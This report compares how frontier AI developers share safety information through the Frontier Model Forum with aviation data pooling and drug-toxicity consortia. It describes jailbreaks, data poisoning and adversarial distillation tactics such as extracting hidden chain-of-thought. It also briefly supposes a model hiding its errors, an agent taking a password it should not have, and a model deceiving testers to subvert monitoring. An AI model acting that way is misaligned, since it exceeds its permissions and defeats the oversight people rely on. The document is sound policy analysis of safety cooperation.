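# How AI Developers Share Safety Information Through the Frontier Model Forum, Compared with Drug and Aviation Consortia

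## The three kinds of consortium and what they are for

In a safety consortium, competing firms share information about how their products fail, or could fail, so that each can prevent harm it might not have foreseen alone. US airlines and their regulator have pooled flight data since 2007, and drug makers have pooled toxicity studies for about as long. Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) began later. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

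### The three cases

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit trade body founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which fund it through fees and have representatives on its board. Its three mandates are sharing information, identifying good safety practice and advancing safety science. Members share reports that each cover one weakness or danger: a jailbreak (a prompt or technique that gets a model past its safeguards), a sign that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems, or evidence that a model could help with a biological weapon. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks among the items exchanged, but gives no numbers.

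In US aviation, data pooling starts with two voluntary programs. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely analyzes the recorded data of its own flights. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), its staff report safety problems with protection from punishment. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) brings the airlines' data together. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's report to Congress, *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2020), ASIAS began in 2007 with fewer than one million digital flight records and had access to more than 31 million by March 2020, along with 500,000 safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The shared unit is a flight record, sometimes with a person's written account. Because one record by itself means little, analysts look for patterns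 across millions of them. A joint government and industry group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), uses the results to choose safety measures.

Drug makers pool evidence about tests for drug toxicity, and failures are included only as data for evaluating those tests. The Critical Path Institute's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* exists because companies had developed better tests that regulators would not accept as proof of safety, partly because each company tested in its own way and nobody had validated the tests independently. For example, the usual sign of kidney damage is creatinine in the blood, which responds slowly even when the injury is severe (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015, *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*). A better biomarker (a measurable biological sign, such as a protein in urine that rises when a drug damages the kidney) would let a trial stop earlier.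 Members have contributed results from more than 90 nonclinical studies and more than ten clinical ones, with the aim of persuading regulators to accept new biomarkers for stated uses. The nearest equivalent in AI would be pooled evidence that a particular test detects a dangerous capability.

### Why rivals share

Safe industries have few accidents to learn from. As the Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) puts it, "Learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely." An organization can study each event more closely, which is the subject of *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), or it can study other organizations' events as well as its own. Suppose a dangerous sequence of cockpit errors occurs once in 100,000 flights. An airline that flies 50,000 times a year has about a 60% chance of seeing no cases in a given year.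 Twenty airlines of that size would together see about ten, enough to start looking for what the cases have in common. Small operators gain the most, and *Safety Data Sharing*, from the US business aviation association NBAA, recommends pooling particularly to operators whose own data are too thin to show them their risks.

AI developers are in a slightly different position. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, each responsible developer has detailed logs of its own systems' failures but no view across the industry. A company with a very large number of users sees plenty of attempted jailbreaks, but it lacks experience of rare, grave events and of attacks that so far have reached only its competitors. The case for pooling is therefore stronger for catastrophic risks than for everyday misuse, where its main benefit is speed. A warning can also change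 a developer's plans. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that revises its safety framework after learning of a new capability elsewhere.

Drug makers are short of money and intellectual property rights as much as data. Another paper with the same main title as Sauer and colleagues' review, *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, notes that getting a safety biomarker accepted takes data on many compounds, which one company cannot easily afford. It also notes that many different companies hold the relevant intellectual property.

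Firms also share because one company's accident can damage all of them. The classic case is nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led US operators to police one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Rees's history of this effort, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the risk they shared. Claims Journal (2010) reported that US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. Utility officials credited the institute with much of the rise. They were not neutral, and much else changed over those thirty years, but their belief that one operator's accident would hurt them all kept the scheme going.

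The same is only partly true of AI. A developer might well win customers from a rival's embarrassing failure, but it would have much less to gain from a disaster that brought new laws and public anger on every developer. The six members have a common interest in preventing that kind of disaster.

### Why they hold back

Useful safety information is often commercially valuable. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, while only government receives details of training. They concede that the two are hard to separate, because a state-of-the-art alignment technique (a method of making a model behave as intended) is a safety measure that also makes the product better. They also worry about free riders, and would give information only to developers that contribute some.

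A company that admits a problem may create evidence against itself. As FOQA spread among US airlines, AVweb's *FOQA* recorded fears that the FAA would take enforcement action against pilots or carriers, that the data would be released under freedom of information law, and that lawyers would obtain it in civil suits. These fears shaped ASIAS. The FAA told Congress that participants would not share sensitive data until ASIAS had protections and rules for de-identification, which removes details that would show which firm or person a record came from. The non-profit MITRE Corporation became the trusted third party that held the data.

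Reputation is a related worry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats it as an engineering problem that can be solved by anonymizing and aggregating the data, but this seems too simple for the Forum. ASIAS had 45 commercial carriers in 2020, many of them flying the same types of aircraft, so a record without a name could have come from any of several airlines. Among six developers with distinctive models, a detailed account of a failure may reveal its source even after careful editing.

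Competition law is another obstacle, because it makes regulators suspicious of rivals who meet to exchange information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines whether safety cooperation could amount to restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets or sharing competitively sensitive information. More practically, Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter a company even when the case would fail. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked a US House subcommittee for clarity about what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and about when the public could obtain information that a company volunteers to an agency (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, identifies contracts as a further obstacle.

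### Sharing, reporting and response

On May 12, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief that distinguishes between the three activities in its title. People often use the first two terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually ahead of any harm | After an incident, within a set period | At once, when someone identifies an incident |
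| Direction | Among all the parties | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

A single event can call for incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. Suppose a developer discovers that a user is getting real help with a pathogen from its model. Closing the account and blocking the technique is incident response. If the event meets a legal threshold, the developer must also notify a government body, which is incident reporting. Describing the technique to the Forum's other five members, so that they can test their own models against it, is information sharing. The Forum handles the information sharing. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, two days after the brief, it said that it has no involvement in mandatory incident reporting.

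The Forum's reason for keeping the functions apart is that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. Aviation's experience with FOQA supports this. But reporting laws bind the Forum's own members, so they have an interest in narrow definitions of a reportable event, and the brief recommends drawing up those definitions with input from those who must report. Aviation also combines the two kinds of data. ASIAS merges airlines' voluntary reports with Mandatory Occurrence Reports from air traffic services, and it protects contributors with a rule that nobody may use ASIAS information to punish. This suggests that voluntary and mandatory reports can be analyzed together if the rule on their use is firm enough.

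### Where near misses fall

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close. A vulnerability is a standing flaw, such as a jailbreak that a developer's own testers find. An attacker's use of that jailbreak is a near miss if it is caught before any damage. Near misses matter most where accidents have become rare. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk in US commercial aviation at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers, and asked whether airlines with so few accidents could keep improving. People can overlook the lesson of a near miss because they take it as proof that their defenses worked.

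The Frontier Model Forum places most near misses under information sharing. The Forum argues in its brief that many will not reach the threshold for a formal report but may still matter for safety, and that voluntary channels generally suit them better. Yet its own agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" (abilities that could cause large-scale harm), so a near miss is covered only if it also reveals one of these. For example, a failure of supervision inside a company, where staff ignored an alarm and were lucky, has no obvious place in the agreement.

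The law is unsettled too. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident and found that those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the EU's AI Act require harm to have happened. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 also require harm, such as a death after the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The fourth does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report it to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent. New York has adopted the same definition. Developers must therefore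 already report some AI near misses.

Older industries also report near misses through both routes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that US nuclear and aviation rules count certain malfunctions as incidents even when nobody is harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, so the Forum is mostly assigning them to voluntary channels that do not exist yet.

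### The questions for a comparison

Anyone who has to judge one of these arrangements, or design a better one, needs to ask five things about it.

1. What do members share, and what may recipients do with it? A flight record and a jailbreak carry different dangers if they leak, and a firm will give more when it knows that a rival cannot turn the material into a product.
2. Under what law do they share it? The fears about penalties, lawsuits and antitrust cases are fears about what courts and agencies might do, and a promise between companies cannot bind either.
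3. Among whom? A small group finds trust easier, but leaves out other developers whose accidents could hurt everyone.
4. How does anyone check that members share what they should? A voluntary exchange can be busy and still miss the worst cases, since those are the ones a company has most reason to keep to itself.
5. Who acts on the information? CAST chooses safety measures from the airlines' pooled evidence, and regulators rule on the drug makers' biomarkers. In the Forum, that work falls mainly to the member companies themselves.

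## What Forum members have agreed to share, and for what uses

### How the agreement came about

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, they gave it the task of building trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and other interested parties to exchange information about AI risks. Their joint statement, in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, took cybersecurity as its model. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers do much the same for one another, disclosing the risks they discover along with the remedies.

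By October 2023 the four companies were designing a process for sharing safety information. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), it would cover vulnerabilities, potentially dangerous capabilities and their mitigations. Some of the companies had already made discoveries relevant to national security, and they hoped to use this work as a case study.

The members took another seventeen months to reach an agreement. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, and the Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it made sure that the right researchers at other member companies heard about jailbreaking vulnerabilities Anthropic had published and threat reports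 OpenAI had published. These briefings were easy for the companies because the work was already public. The agreement, which the Forum announced on March 28, 2025, also covers findings that a company may never publish.

All six members signed the agreement. Meserole described it to Congress as a voluntary "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the ordinary terms of membership. In February 2026 the Forum reported that it had protocols in place and that members had used them. The May 2026 issue brief listed the ways recipients may use the information, which neither earlier announcement had done.

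The founders named governments and other stakeholders as participants in the exchange, but in May 2026 only the six companies were taking part. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a pilot and plans to bring in other developers. Many developers also have their own voluntary channels to US agencies, as Meserole told Congress, but through those channels an agency hears from one company at a time.

### The three categories

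Everything members share under the agreement must be specific to frontier AI and relate to a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern. The Forum's stated aim is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A flaw in a company's payroll software would belong with the older bodies that industries use to share ordinary cybersecurity information.

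Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in a model's training data. Universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, are good candidates for sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a developer that finds one has good reason to think its competitors need to know.

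Threats are attempts to access a model without authorization or to manipulate it. If intruders tried to steal a model's weights, for instance, the developer could share what it knew about who they were, how they got in and what traces they left. The definition fits attacks on models better than attacks made with them. Meserole mentioned malware, seen in the fall of 2025, that used general-purpose models to write malicious functions as it needed them. A developer could probably still share that case as a failure of safeguards or as evidence of a dangerous cyber capability, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

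The Forum's examples of capabilities of concern are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and "model autonomy". Evidence of such capabilities might come from a benchmark such as the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes this test as 322 questions, many with photographs, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. If a new model scored far above its predecessors, its developer could warn the others that their next models might do the same. Unlike a jailbreak report, which identifies a problem to fix now, this warning would give them time to prepare safeguards.

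Even so, members may not want to share every such result. Ten days before it announced the agreement, the Forum published a scheme that sorts the results of biosafety evaluations into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those a company should keep private. The scheme reflected members' early thinking, and the Forum has not said how it fits with the agreement.

The published definitions also cover only problems, although the October 2023 plan had included mitigations, which are often the most valuable part for a competitor. Members do seem to share mitigations in practice, since the Forum says that "enhanced safety protocols" have passed between companies.

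### The nine permitted uses

A recipient may use shared information only for the purposes in the Forum's list.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers | Solely for safety and security |
| Safe development of models | Change development practices, for example by generating synthetic data for fine-tuning | Safety-specific practices; data to address known safety gaps |
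| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance | Safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-teaming exercises (simulated attacks) | Finding and reducing safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attacks | Safety and security only |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations | None beyond that purpose |
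| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | Must relate directly to AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot odd behavior, intrusion or misuse | Safety and security only |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses | The recipient's own systems |

A company that receives a jailbreak from a rival may try it on its own model, train the model to resist it and watch for customers who attempt it. The company may not use the jailbreak to make its product more capable, to plan a sales campaign around the rival's weakness or to work out what the rival will release next. The permission for vulnerability assessments covers only the recipient's own systems, so it does not allow the company to probe the rival's model.

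The list also omits warning people outside the exchange, so nothing on it clearly allows a member that learns of a serious flaw in a competitor's model to tell its customers, the public or a government agency. The full agreement may cover this, but the Forum has not published it.

All nine headings depend on a member's purpose, which is hard for outsiders to observe. Suppose a member receives several thousand prompts that draw hacking advice out of a model. It may generate variations on them and train its own model to refuse, a kind of fine-tuning the list allows. Training on the same prompts paired with good answers would instead produce a model that is better at hacking. "Safety research" is the loosest heading because, as Kolt and colleagues observed, alignment work often improves the product too.

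### Cases at the edge

It is unclear whether the categories cover some events that involve no attacker. For example, a mistake in training might reward a model for hiding its errors, and the developer might notice only later. The definition of a vulnerability seems to cover this, since the model no longer works as intended. But the Forum's examples (jailbreaks, hostile inputs, poisoned data and "other attempts to bypass model safeguards") mostly involve someone trying to defeat the model. A company lawyer could therefore argue that the agreement covers the finding or that it doesn't, depending on whether they wanted to share it. A failed training run that only wasted money is clearly outside the agreement, and there is little safety reason to include it.

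Whether a near miss in internal use fits a sharing category depends on its cause. Suppose an AI agent working inside a developer's network gets hold of a password it should not have, and an engineer stops it before it does any damage. If the developer concludes that the agent was more capable of acting alone than anyone had thought, it can share this under "model autonomy". If it concludes that someone had set the permissions too widely and nobody was reading the alerts, no category fits. The second lesson may be more useful, though, because five other companies could check their own permissions right away.

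A model that deceives its testers is harder to classify under the agreement. The agreement refers to capabilities, but many models are capable of misleading a tester, and the new information is often that a particular model did so. The closest example is again "model autonomy." The Forum also lists loss of control among the risks that its May brief addresses, so the agreement probably covers a serious case. However, the Forum's published definitions do not mention deception, which California's SB 53 names explicitly.

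These doubts matter even though sharing is voluntary. The agreement comes with legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and these may not cover information outside the three categories.

### What members have exchanged

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, members have shared vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols, and this material has supported their efforts to make their models safer. A jailbreak repository is more useful than separate reports because a developer can run the whole collection against a new model before release and see which jailbreaks still work. By May, the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

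The Forum has not described any of these improvements. The claim is plausible, since a company that finds a rival's jailbreak working on its own model has good reason to fix it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange prevented something serious or only saved engineers some time.

The Forum gives a little more detail about dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, someone who asks a model to find a weak point in network software may want to fix it or exploit it. Members have used the agreement to develop documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to such requests in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing whether models respond that way. In February the Forum said it hoped to share more about these resources later in the year.

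In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors combine scores for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened the method to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. Without a common scale, two companies may judge the same jailbreak differently, and a team may work on a minor problem before a dangerous one.

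A rating could make the exchange more useful, because a company that sent a jailbreak could also tell the others how urgently to deal with it. For now the method covers only cyber jailbreaks. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores, and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum presents the method as part of its cybersecurity work rather than as a result of the exchange, so readers can learn little from the publication about how much information members share.

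### What is not public

The official record is thin. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates: the announcement, the progress report and the May 2026 brief. The annual report gives the Forum's revenue ($2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025) but no figures for the exchange. Felstead, writing in November 2025, found very few public details about how members share information. The documents of 2026 filled in the permitted uses but still leave out:

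- the text of the agreement, including its confidentiality terms and any rule on passing information to others;
- the number of reports that members have exchanged, in total or by category;
- how long a company takes to report a problem after finding it, and how long recipients take to act;
- what each member contributes, and whether some mostly receive;
- any duty to share (the word "voluntary" suggests that there is none);
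- any penalty for holding information back, or for using it outside the nine purposes.

Some of this secrecy makes sense. A collection of working jailbreaks would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and the Forum says that some of its resources are too sensitive to release. But attackers would learn nothing useful if the Forum announced only totals, such as that members had exchanged 40 vulnerabilities in a year and fixed most of them within a week. The FAA reports totals of this kind for ASIAS. Figures for each company would be harder to publish and to interpret, because a low number could mean that a developer had few problems or that it reported few.

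Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for this sort of information. They are friendly critics who want developers to use the Forum's channel heavily and the public to know how much developers use it.

### Signals of distillation

The most specific account of an exchange is a press report, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, it says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum in April 2026 to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Adversarial distillation means training a model on a rival's outputs, at scale and against the rival's terms of service.

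In adversarial distillation, a copier sends many prompts to a powerful "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model on them. Copiers most value answers that include the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before reaching a conclusion. Developers usually hide this reasoning from users, so copiers try to extract it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes copiers asking for full reasoning on hard scientific problems, submitting draft reasoning for the model to correct, and having the model grade other answers and explain its marks.

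Copying is hard to detect because honest users do all of these things too. A single customer who wants worked solutions to mathematics problems may well be a student. The scale and pattern of the requests are more likely to reveal a copier, but a copier that uses several companies' models shows each company only part of the pattern. Pooling these signs across companies should therefore help, for the same reason it helps with other attacks.

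It also protects the companies' revenue. A company whose student model performs nearly as well as its teacher can take customers from the teacher's developer without paying for the original research, even if the student is perfectly safe.

The Forum argues that distillation is a security risk because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. A model distilled for coding, for example, may keep most of the teacher's skill but learn little or none of its safety training. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals can use distillation to improve their own AI faster, and that state-linked groups can then use that AI against the United States. He also warned that when a developer releases a distilled model openly, any criminal can use it without safeguards. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has been accused of distilling US models and whose AI has been used by attackers.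 In his view, efforts to secure critical infrastructure will fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

This last claim goes too far, since a water company that patches its systems is safer from attackers whatever model they use. The rest of the argument is persuasive, but it applies more to some of the capabilities copiers want than to others. The Forum lists coding and scientific reasoning among the copiers' targets, and the danger there is easy to see. It also lists general reasoning and image interpretation, where the danger is less direct but the commercial loss is just as clear. Capable open-weight models pose the same problem even when they weren't trained by distillation, because anyone can strip their safeguards.

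The agreement has no good way to separate protecting the public from protecting a company's market position. Signs of distillation fit its definition of a threat because the copier is using the model without authorization. Recipients may use them "solely for safety and security purposes", but closing a copier's account serves both aims. Cooperating against a competitor also raises more antitrust concerns than cooperating against a hacker, and Meserole asked for official guidance on distillation in particular.

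A commercial motive can help a safety exchange by giving companies a reason to staff the channel, answer messages quickly and get used to dealing with one another. They may then find it easier to share information about biological risks. But distillation could crowd out subjects in which no company has money at stake. Without figures by category, it is impossible to know whether distillation is a small part of what they share or most of it.

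### The case for a narrow scope

The Forum regards the agreement's narrow scope as a strength. According to its May brief, a well-defined set of risks lets the Forum bring together the teams at each company that are building defenses against those risks, and give them information they can act on. The teams keep taking part because they get something useful. A vague mandate can bury people in reports that lack context or are irrelevant to their decisions, and important reports can get lost because nobody is responsible for handling them. Meserole made the same case to Congress when he asked for "signal rather than volume".

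This point applies especially well to jailbreaks, because each report is useful by itself and it is obvious which team should receive it.

Others want a wider exchange. *AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They envisioned systems that would carry incident reports and security lessons as well as threat intelligence, and would connect developers with government and the rest of industry. Felstead lists developers telling each other about incidents and near misses as a separate form of cooperation, because it lets each learn from the others' failures.

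Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus on what outside researchers find. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that elicit help with biological and similar weapons, but researchers must first sign confidentiality agreements that leave unclear whether they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The company that receives the report may then be the only one able to warn the others. The Forum is an obvious channel for such warnings, but the public record does not show whether companies use it that way.

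The Forum's argument against noise concerns the quality of reports, not which subjects they should cover. A one-page account of how an agent obtained a password, with the setting that would have prevented it, is as easy to act on as a jailbreak report. The argument is stronger against collecting minor events in bulk. An engineer at another company can learn almost nothing from one ignored alert or one odd test result, and hundreds of them would be a nuisance. They become useful only if somebody has the time and skill to study them together, and the Forum has published nothing that describes a staff of analysts to do this. Airlines had the same problem with flight records and dealt with it by giving the analysis to a separate organization.

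## How airlines pool flight data and act on it

An approach is unstable when an airliner nears the runway too high, too fast or descending too steeply. Most unstable approaches still end in an ordinary landing, and without recorders few people outside the cockpit would know about them. In the US, data from one unstable approach can pass from the aircraft to the airline, then to a pool that covers nearly all airline flying, and then to people who can change how everyone flies.

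### Inside one airline

When a jet descends toward a runway at 1,300 feet per minute, a quick access recorder on board stores that rate along with the jet's speed, position, engine settings and other data. According to the FAA's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), some recorders handle more than 2,000 measurements, most taken once a second. Maintenance staff later retrieve the data, or the aircraft transmits them wirelessly.

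The airline's software compares the flight with limits that the airline has chosen. One of the FAA's example limits is a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on approach, so the software would flag this flight as an "event" and grade its severity. Analysts then check whether the event is real, because a faulty sensor or a proper but unusual maneuver can produce a false one. For example, a pilot who switches to a parallel runway will seem to be off course if the software is still measuring against the original runway.

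A team from the airline and its pilots reviews the valid events without knowing who was flying, because the software hides the crew's identity at the start. Only a gatekeeper can look it up, and only for a limited time. The gatekeeper is usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' association, and nobody may contact the crew about an event unless the gatekeeper agrees. Talking to the crew can be valuable because the recorder captures what the aircraft did but not why. In this case, the flight's captain might explain that a controller kept the jet high to avoid other traffic and then left it too little distance to descend gently.

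The crew can also explain the late descent in an ASAP report. A committee of airline managers, union representatives and FAA staff decides whether to accept the report and what to do about it. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the committee excludes reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. The protection from punishment applies to the reports it accepts. Air traffic controllers have a similar program, and a separate arrangement links a pilot's report with a controller's report of the same event, so the airline may get both accounts of the descent.

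The FAA recommends looking at many flights together to find the causes of problems. An analyst might compare the average maximum descent rate below 2,000 feet for each airport and aircraft type. If every type descends too fast at one airport, the likely cause is the approach procedure or the way controllers handle traffic there. If only one type does, the airline should look at that aircraft type or at how its crews are trained.

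The airline can change its own training right away. It must also invite its FAA inspectors to review the trends at least once a quarter, and the inspectors check whether its corrections are working. According to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a 2026 filing about the cost of the program, 57 operators had FOQA programs and four more were waiting for approval.

### From one airline to the whole industry

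An airline cannot redesign an airport's approach or see whether other airlines' crews have the same trouble with it, but it can send its data to ASIAS, usually every month. The FAA requires an operator with an approved program to give summary data to its local FAA office, but sharing with ASIAS is voluntary.

MITRE de-identifies the airlines' data, combines them with radar, weather and airport records, and gives participants the results on dashboards. An airline can use the dashboards to compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry's rate. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, no airline had a robust way to do this before 2008. ASIAS does not investigate individual events.

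Participants agreed in 2015 to let analysts match their data flight by flight. An analyst studying the steep descent could then see the recorder data, the radar track and the weather together. According to its own published history, ASIAS needed this kind of matching for a 2021 study of faults in instrument landing systems, which use radio signals to guide aircraft to a runway.

Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. In its 2026 filing, the FAA says they account for 99% of operations in US airspace, but that figure probably dates from about 2018, because the same passage gives the program's age as 11 years.

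Even a large pool can have gaps and delays. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that ASIAS had enough airline data for statistically significant analysis within two years, but had more than it needed on some aircraft types and was missing other data. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear on the dashboards. That delay is tolerable for a badly designed runway approach, which will still be there next year, but it would be too long for AI developers because a jailbreak can spread in days.

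### Why twenty airlines can see what one cannot

Pooling flight data turns up more cases of a rare hazard and also helps analysts tell whether a few cases are due to chance or a sign that something has changed.

Suppose twenty airlines each fly 50,000 approaches a year, and a hazard normally occurs in 1 of every 100,000 approaches. A new procedure at one airport then triples the hazard's rate across the industry. The table compares an airline that raises an alarm at four cases a year with a pool that raises an alarm at twenty. It assumes that cases occur independently and that every airline faces the same risk.

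| | One airline | Twenty airlines together |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches in a year | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected cases in a normal year | 0.5 | 10 |
| Expected cases after the change | 1.5 | 30 |
| Cases needed to raise the alarm | 4 | 20 |
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal year | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Chance of noticing the change within a year | 7% | 98% |

The single airline could raise the alarm at two cases instead. It would then notice the change 44% of the time, but it would have a false alarm in 9% of normal years. If all twenty airlines did this separately, about two of them, on average, would have a false alarm in a normal year.

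Pooling the data also makes the cause easier to find. About 20 of the 30 cases would be at the airport with the new procedure, which would stand out at once. An airline with only one or two of those cases could easily blame its pilots instead of the procedure.

Airlines set their own FOQA limits, so one airline might flag a descent that another considers normal. Analysts therefore have to apply a single definition to all the pooled data before they count cases.

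### Choosing a fix and tracking it

When the pooled data reveal a problem, CAST can adopt a "safety enhancement", which might be a new procedure, better training or a change to equipment. ASIAS then helps check whether it works. According to an FAA paper published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, ASIAS monitors known risks, evaluates existing measures and looks for new risks. If the problem were steep descents at one airport, for example, CAST might support a redesigned approach, and analysts would check whether the rate of steep descents there fell.

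The first enhancements based on ASIAS data came in 2009, after a study of cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground. In 2014 CAST adopted measures to deal with aircraft straying from their planned departure routes. These measures were based entirely on ASIAS data, and no accident or incident had prompted them.

ASIAS has also studied unstable approaches, on a smaller scale. Its 2020 study of private and business aircraft that approached too fast or too high led to a safety briefing reminding crews to watch for the problem. A briefing is a weak remedy because it depends on pilots remembering it at a busy moment.

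The fix in Denver was stronger. Aircraft approaching two parallel runways there were setting off collision warnings, so in 2022 the airport adopted an approach to one runway that is angled three degrees from the usual line. This keeps the aircraft farther apart even if a pilot forgets the briefing. ASIAS provided analysis for the decision, but the whole effort took about a decade.

### NASA's channel for individuals

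Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also report a problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA and NASA set up in 1976. NASA runs it so that the FAA does not handle reporters' identities, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement. People can report through ASAP or the controllers' program, or directly, even if their employer has no safety program.

NASA's analysts read each report for urgent hazards and alert the people who can deal with them. They then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and classify the result so others can search for it. The public database goes back to 1988. NASA also sends bulletins and newsletters, holds monthly calls with the industry and does studies on request.

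The crew in the steep descent could use this channel to describe what happened and suggest a fix, and a pilot at another airline could read their account. ASIAS makes this harder because participants mostly see combined figures. But NASA's reports are a poor guide to how often something happens, because people choose whether to write them. Reports of steep descents might rise because the descents became more common, or only because a newsletter had mentioned them.

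### How much of the safety gain came from sharing

CAST began in 1997 with the goal of cutting fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80% in ten years. In the fall of 2007, it reported an 83% reduction. ASIAS describes this as a drop in the rate of fatal accidents, while *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a reference page on the program, describes it as a drop in fatality risk. The measures differ because a rate of fatal accidents counts each accident once, no matter how many people die.

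ASIAS cannot have caused this improvement, because the program began in October 2007, just as CAST was announcing the result. Some airlines were already analyzing their own flight data and staff reports, which may have helped. But CAST's figure is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and much else changed in those years. BoltFlight's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (Cast)*, which summarizes an FAA fact sheet, credits new aircraft technology and regulation alongside CAST's work.

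US commercial aviation became more than 40 times safer over a much longer period of several decades, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022). An 83% reduction makes flying about six times safer, so a large part of the gain probably came at other times.

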